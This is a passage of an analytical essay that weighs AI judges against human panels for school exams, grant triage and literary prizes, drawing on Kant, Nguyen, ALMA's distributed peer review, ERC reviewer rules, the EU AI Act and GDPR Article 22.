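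Letting people help write the standard isn't a complete answer either. Nguyen took part in a campaign to defend a university's humanities departments, which settled on targets for the number of posts and the racial diversity of staff. Many of the staff also cared about creativity, but it wasn't among the targets because they had no way to track it across departments over the years. Nguyen calls this value swamping, in which people choose their shared goals themselves but end up with only those that are easy to state and count.

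Nguyen thinks some standards should be shared. Everyone benefits from a clear, shared target for vaccination or carbon emissions, but such a target is much less useful for music or fitness. Nguyen recommends "value federalism", in which people set some standards for a whole country, some for a town and some for themselves, much as a federal state divides its laws.

Legitimacy therefore depends mostly on who sets the standard and who can change it. A school board that debated an AI judge in public, chose it knowingly and could drop it next year might have a better claim to speak for local parents than an unelected human panel. A board that bought a popular product with its default settings would have a much weaker claim.

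### Judging for yourself

An old argument against delegating matters of taste is that people should judge them for themselves. In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant writes, "Taste lays claim simply to autonomy." His example is a young poet who is convinced that his poem is beautiful although the public and his friends disagree. The poet may adapt to their taste to win recognition, but he does so against his own judgment. He freely gives up his old opinion only later, when practice has sharpened that judgment.

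Kant thinks that someone who calls a flower beautiful expects everybody to agree, so he doesn't mean that one person's taste is as good as another's. But neither agreement nor rules can prove that something is beautiful. If you find a building ugly, a hundred people praising it may make you wonder whether you have seen enough buildings, but they can't make you find it beautiful. And if someone lists every ingredient of a dish, and you like them all, you still have to taste the dish to know whether you like it.

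On Kant's view, an AI score can predict that a poem will please most readers and can give you a reason to reread it, but it can't replace your own judgment. The same is true of a verdict from five distinguished critics, so Kant gives readers no reason to trust a human jury over an AI one. But on his argument, a juror who votes for a novel because software ranked it first hasn't made a judgment of taste.

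Nguyen agrees that people should make up their own minds about art but gives a different reason. In Nguyen's view, people try to reach correct judgments about art because the trying is worthwhile, as climbers try to reach the top of a cliff for the sake of the climb. Nguyen gives the example of Brandon, who sees art only with an audio guide. He looks where it tells him to look, checks that he can see each quality it describes, and accepts its verdict. His opinions are mostly right, but Nguyen thinks he misses the value of working out the judgments for himself.

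This explains why people happily rely on a doctor's opinion of a rash, where the point is to have the right answer, but not on a critic's opinion of a film. Nguyen groups science, history and the courts with medicine, and games, exercise and education with art. Nguyen (2023), in *Art as a Shelter from Science*, adds that expert opinion about art is perfectly usable, and that people avoid relying on it because they have adopted a social norm, like the rules of a game. If so, a community could decide that the norm applies to what its members think of books but not to how a prize sorts its entries.

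The account also gives a test for using AI well. A student who asks a chatbot to score her poem, gets a 6 and stops thinking about it is in Brandon's position. If the chatbot's feedback is that the third stanza repeats the second, and she rereads them to check, she is doing more judging than before. Nguyen accepts recommendations for the same reason, since they help people choose what to attend to.

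The argument about skill is more practical. Kant's poet improves through practice, and examiners and editors presumably do too. If an AI marks all the routine essays, it's unclear how anyone would learn enough to check its marks. This loss of skill is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it among essay markers or grant reviewers. Even if the argument is right, it only supports having people do a regular share of the judging. In Texas, people still score about a quarter of the answers, which may be enough to keep them in practice.

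### The case against human panels

Human judges have serious faults, some of which get worse when the judges have more people to assess. Until 2019, panels of astronomers decided who could observe with ALMA, a large radio telescope in Chile. Carpenter and Corvillón (2026) report in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* that the number of panel reviewers rose from 49 to 158 in eight years. Each reviewer had to assess roughly 100 proposals, more than most people can read with equal care, and then fly to a meeting.

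Human judgments are also noisy, and people are biased in ways they don't notice, as Wennerås and Wold showed with the Swedish fellowships. The owner of a biased AI judge can try to correct it for all later decisions, but correcting a thousand reviewers is much harder.

A panel of many human judges may also have less varied tastes than its size suggests. Nearly all the writers who judged passages for Chakrabarty and Dhillon came from leading American writing programmes. Five novelists who studied together, review each other and live in the same city may have tastes that are not much more varied than those of one AI judge. Comparing AI judges with an ideal panel would be unfair, because few institutions have ever assembled one.

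Finally, many people get no judgment on their work. A teacher with 150 pupils can't comment on every draft, and a first-time novelist may send out a manuscript for years and receive only form rejections. An AI reader costs almost nothing and can reply the same evening. Evidence on how much its comments help is limited, but feedback is a much safer use of AI than verdicts because the writer can ignore it. Convergence is still a risk if everyone gets the same advice, although in Kumar and colleagues' experiment short comments made people's ideas only slightly more alike.

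### What European rules require

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the EU, is unusually strict about how reviewers use AI. The ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (March 2026) sets out two principles, that reviewers must not delegate the evaluation and that they must keep proposals confidential.

Reviewers may not ask an AI to assess a proposal's merit or novelty, draft a review for them to edit, or summarise the proposal so that they can avoid reading it in full. The ban also covers models that run on the reviewer's own computer, so it isn't only meant to prevent leaks. Reviewers may use AI to search for information on the topic, polish their language, or expand their own bullet points into paragraphs if the tool is secure and adds no new judgments.

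The most debatable rule is that reviewers may not ask an AI whether their finished review misses an important point. This could stop them from catching mistakes. The ERC reasons that deciding what matters in a proposal is part of the reviewer's job. The rule could also be defended as a way to keep reviews independent, though the guidelines don't make this argument. If every reviewer asked the same few models what they had missed, they would tend to add the same points.

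The EU's AI Act (2024) instead allows AI judges in education but classes some of them as high-risk, including systems that decide admissions or evaluate what students have learned. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Not every AI system in a listed sector is high-risk, as the law firm Lewis Silkin notes in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention research grants or literary prizes.

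These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date for education and employment systems to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also largely exempts systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A state exam board that installed an AI essay marker in November 2027 and didn't significantly change its design could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the duties applied.

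Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation generally can't use automated means alone to make a decision that has legal effects on a person or affects them about as seriously. It can if a contract makes this necessary, a law with safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

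In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can count as a solely automated decision if somebody else relies heavily on it. An institution therefore can't avoid the rule just by having a person sign off whatever the software recommends. It is less clear whether losing a research grant is serious enough for the rule to apply. In Britain, where CRANE's software turned down proposals, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is looser, permitting most solely automated decisions as long as people can find out about them, contest them and get a human to intervene.

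The AI Act and the GDPR protect individuals from bad or unaccountable decisions, but neither limits how many institutions can rely on the same judge. A single company could mark every school essay in Europe and comply with both laws if it documented its system and people could oversee it.

### Ways to divide the work

Institutions don't have to choose between a human panel and a machine. The table compares six designs.

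| Design | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| AI as second marker | A human mark for every piece of work, plus a check on careless marking | Saves no time compared with one human marker |
| People read every rejection | Good work that the AI misjudged | Much of the time that triage saves |
| Several different judges | Variety, and a chance for unusual work | More money, and different products may share one standard |
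| Random selection among good proposals | Applicants whom one standard would always place just below the line | Whatever the reviewers could have learned by comparing those proposals |
| Distributed peer review (applicants review each other) | Many independent human readings | Applicants' time, and some poor reviews |
| Criteria set locally | A community's own values | Easy comparison between places |

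A less obvious risk of using AI as a second marker is that lecturers may start to mark like it. Suppose a lecturer gives a daring essay 78, the AI gives it 62, and the gap triggers a review that takes her an hour. After a few such reviews, she may start giving daring essays 68. No study described here has tested this, but departments could check whether lecturers' marks move toward the AI's over a few years.

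Having people read every proposal the AI rejects works only if they don't defer to the AI. A funder could hide the AI's verdicts by mixing in proposals that it passed. If the AI rejected 20 of 200 proposals, people could read those 20 and 20 others without knowing which were which, and still read only a fifth of the total. But if the AI rejected half, as CRANE's tool did, the same check would mean reading every proposal.

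Random selection suits the middle of a field, where reviewers can't confidently rank the proposals. Suppose 100 proposals compete for 20 grants, and reviewers can confidently pick the ten best and the 60 weakest. The funder can draw lots for the other ten grants among the remaining 30 proposals, giving each a one in three chance. An applicant who lands in this group three years running has about a 70% chance of winning at least once (1 − (2/3)³), whereas a single judge that always placed her just below the line would reject her every time. The draw doesn't help applicants whom the first sort puts among the weakest, so it doesn't make AI triage safe.

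Distributed peer review has the best evidence, mostly from astronomy. Since 2021, ALMA has had each applicant team name a reviewer who ranks ten other proposals, and a team that misses the review deadline has its own proposal rejected. In 2025, 1,106 reviewers wrote about 16,000 reviews, so ten people read every proposal, without any meetings.

Carpenter and Corvillón used more than 20,000 proposals to compare the results with those of the earlier panels. The two systems ranked similar kinds of proposals highly, and the top-ranked proposals covered a similar range of science. The telescope introduced anonymous proposals at the same time, so nobody can separate the effects of the two changes. Reviewers rated 10% of the written comments in 2025 as low quality, and junior reviewers did no worse than senior ones.

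Individual reviewers still disagreed a great deal. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports that the ranks given to a typical ALMA proposal had a spread of 2.63 places. The comparable figure for panels was 2.59 before they met and 2.40 after discussion. Ranks drawn at random from 1 to 10 would have a spread of about 2.7 to 2.9, depending on the formula. So most of the value comes from averaging ten weak opinions, and discussion adds a little.

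The results suggest that adding judges does not necessarily increase variety. Teams from North America and Europe ranked above average under both systems, and teams from Chile and East Asia ranked below average, although East Asian teams did better after the change. This pattern could reflect real differences in the proposals or a preference that astronomers share whether there are 150 of them judging or a thousand.

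The rules for reviewers can also push them toward one standard. In a 2013 trial at the US National Science Foundation, applicants each ranked seven rival proposals, and those whose rankings matched the overall ranking could move their own bid up by as many as two places. This rewards care, but also rewards guessing what everyone else will think. A reviewer who loved a strange proposal could have helped her own bid by ranking it low. ALMA gets the work done without that incentive by threatening to reject the bids of people who don't finish their reviews.

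### Four judgments compared

The reasons for human judges apply with different force to different jobs. The ratings below are rough and open to argument.

| Reason to use many people | Spelling test | Final school exam | Grant triage | Literary prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on contested criteria | None | Some, for essays | Some | Strong |
| A chance for unusual work | None | Some | Strong | Strong |
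| Accountability and appeal | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Deciding what a community values | Weak | Some | Some | Strong |
| Keeping judges' skill | Weak | Some | Some | Strong |

Software should usually mark spelling tests, because the same answers should get the same mark and a teacher can correct an error in seconds. Somebody has to decide whether "color" counts as correct in a British school, but only once. A teacher might still want to mark some tests by hand to see which words confuse her pupils, even if she trusts the software's marks.

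A final school exam is a harder case because one result can decide whether a pupil gets into college, and because schools teach to the exam. AI marking looks reasonable for answers with a detailed mark scheme if people mark a regular sample and hear every appeal free of charge. For long essays, the evidence so far supports using AI only as a second marker.

Informed people could still disagree about the essays. Someone who cares most about equal treatment could point out that two human examiners often give the same script different marks, which already harms pupils. Someone who worries more about what a national exam does to children's writing might accept those errors to avoid having every school teach to the preferences of a single AI marker. Better data on marking accuracy wouldn't settle this, because the disagreement is about how to weigh a known unfairness to individuals against a possible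 loss to everyone.

For grant triage, the evidence is against letting an AI reject large numbers of proposals alone. Letting it make a small cut, with blind human checks, is easier to defend, and distributed review lets a funder get every proposal read without hiring hundreds of reviewers. But if a scheme receives 1,000 bids for 20 grants, 980 will lose either way, and applicants might reasonably prefer a quick rejection from a machine to waiting six months for a human one. Others would say that a researcher who spent a month on a proposal deserves a human reader, and that a funder who can't provide one should invite fewer bids.

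The case for keeping human judges is strongest for literary prizes. Much of the interest in a prize lies in knowing that particular jurors loved the book and will defend it, and their verdict isn't a measurement that a better instrument could improve. A bad decision does less harm than in an exam because writers can enter other prizes, as long as those prizes don't all use the same judge.

Even there, the organisers of a small prize may be unable to read every entry. If each of the Hoshi award's 2,107 entries took ten minutes to read, one person would need about 350 hours. Organisers who can't manage that could have volunteers do the first reading and use AI only to rescue stories the volunteers rejected, never to remove any. Some writers would welcome the second chance. Others would object that the rescued stories would all be the kind the AI rates highly, and would rather be rejected by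 a careless human reader than win that way.
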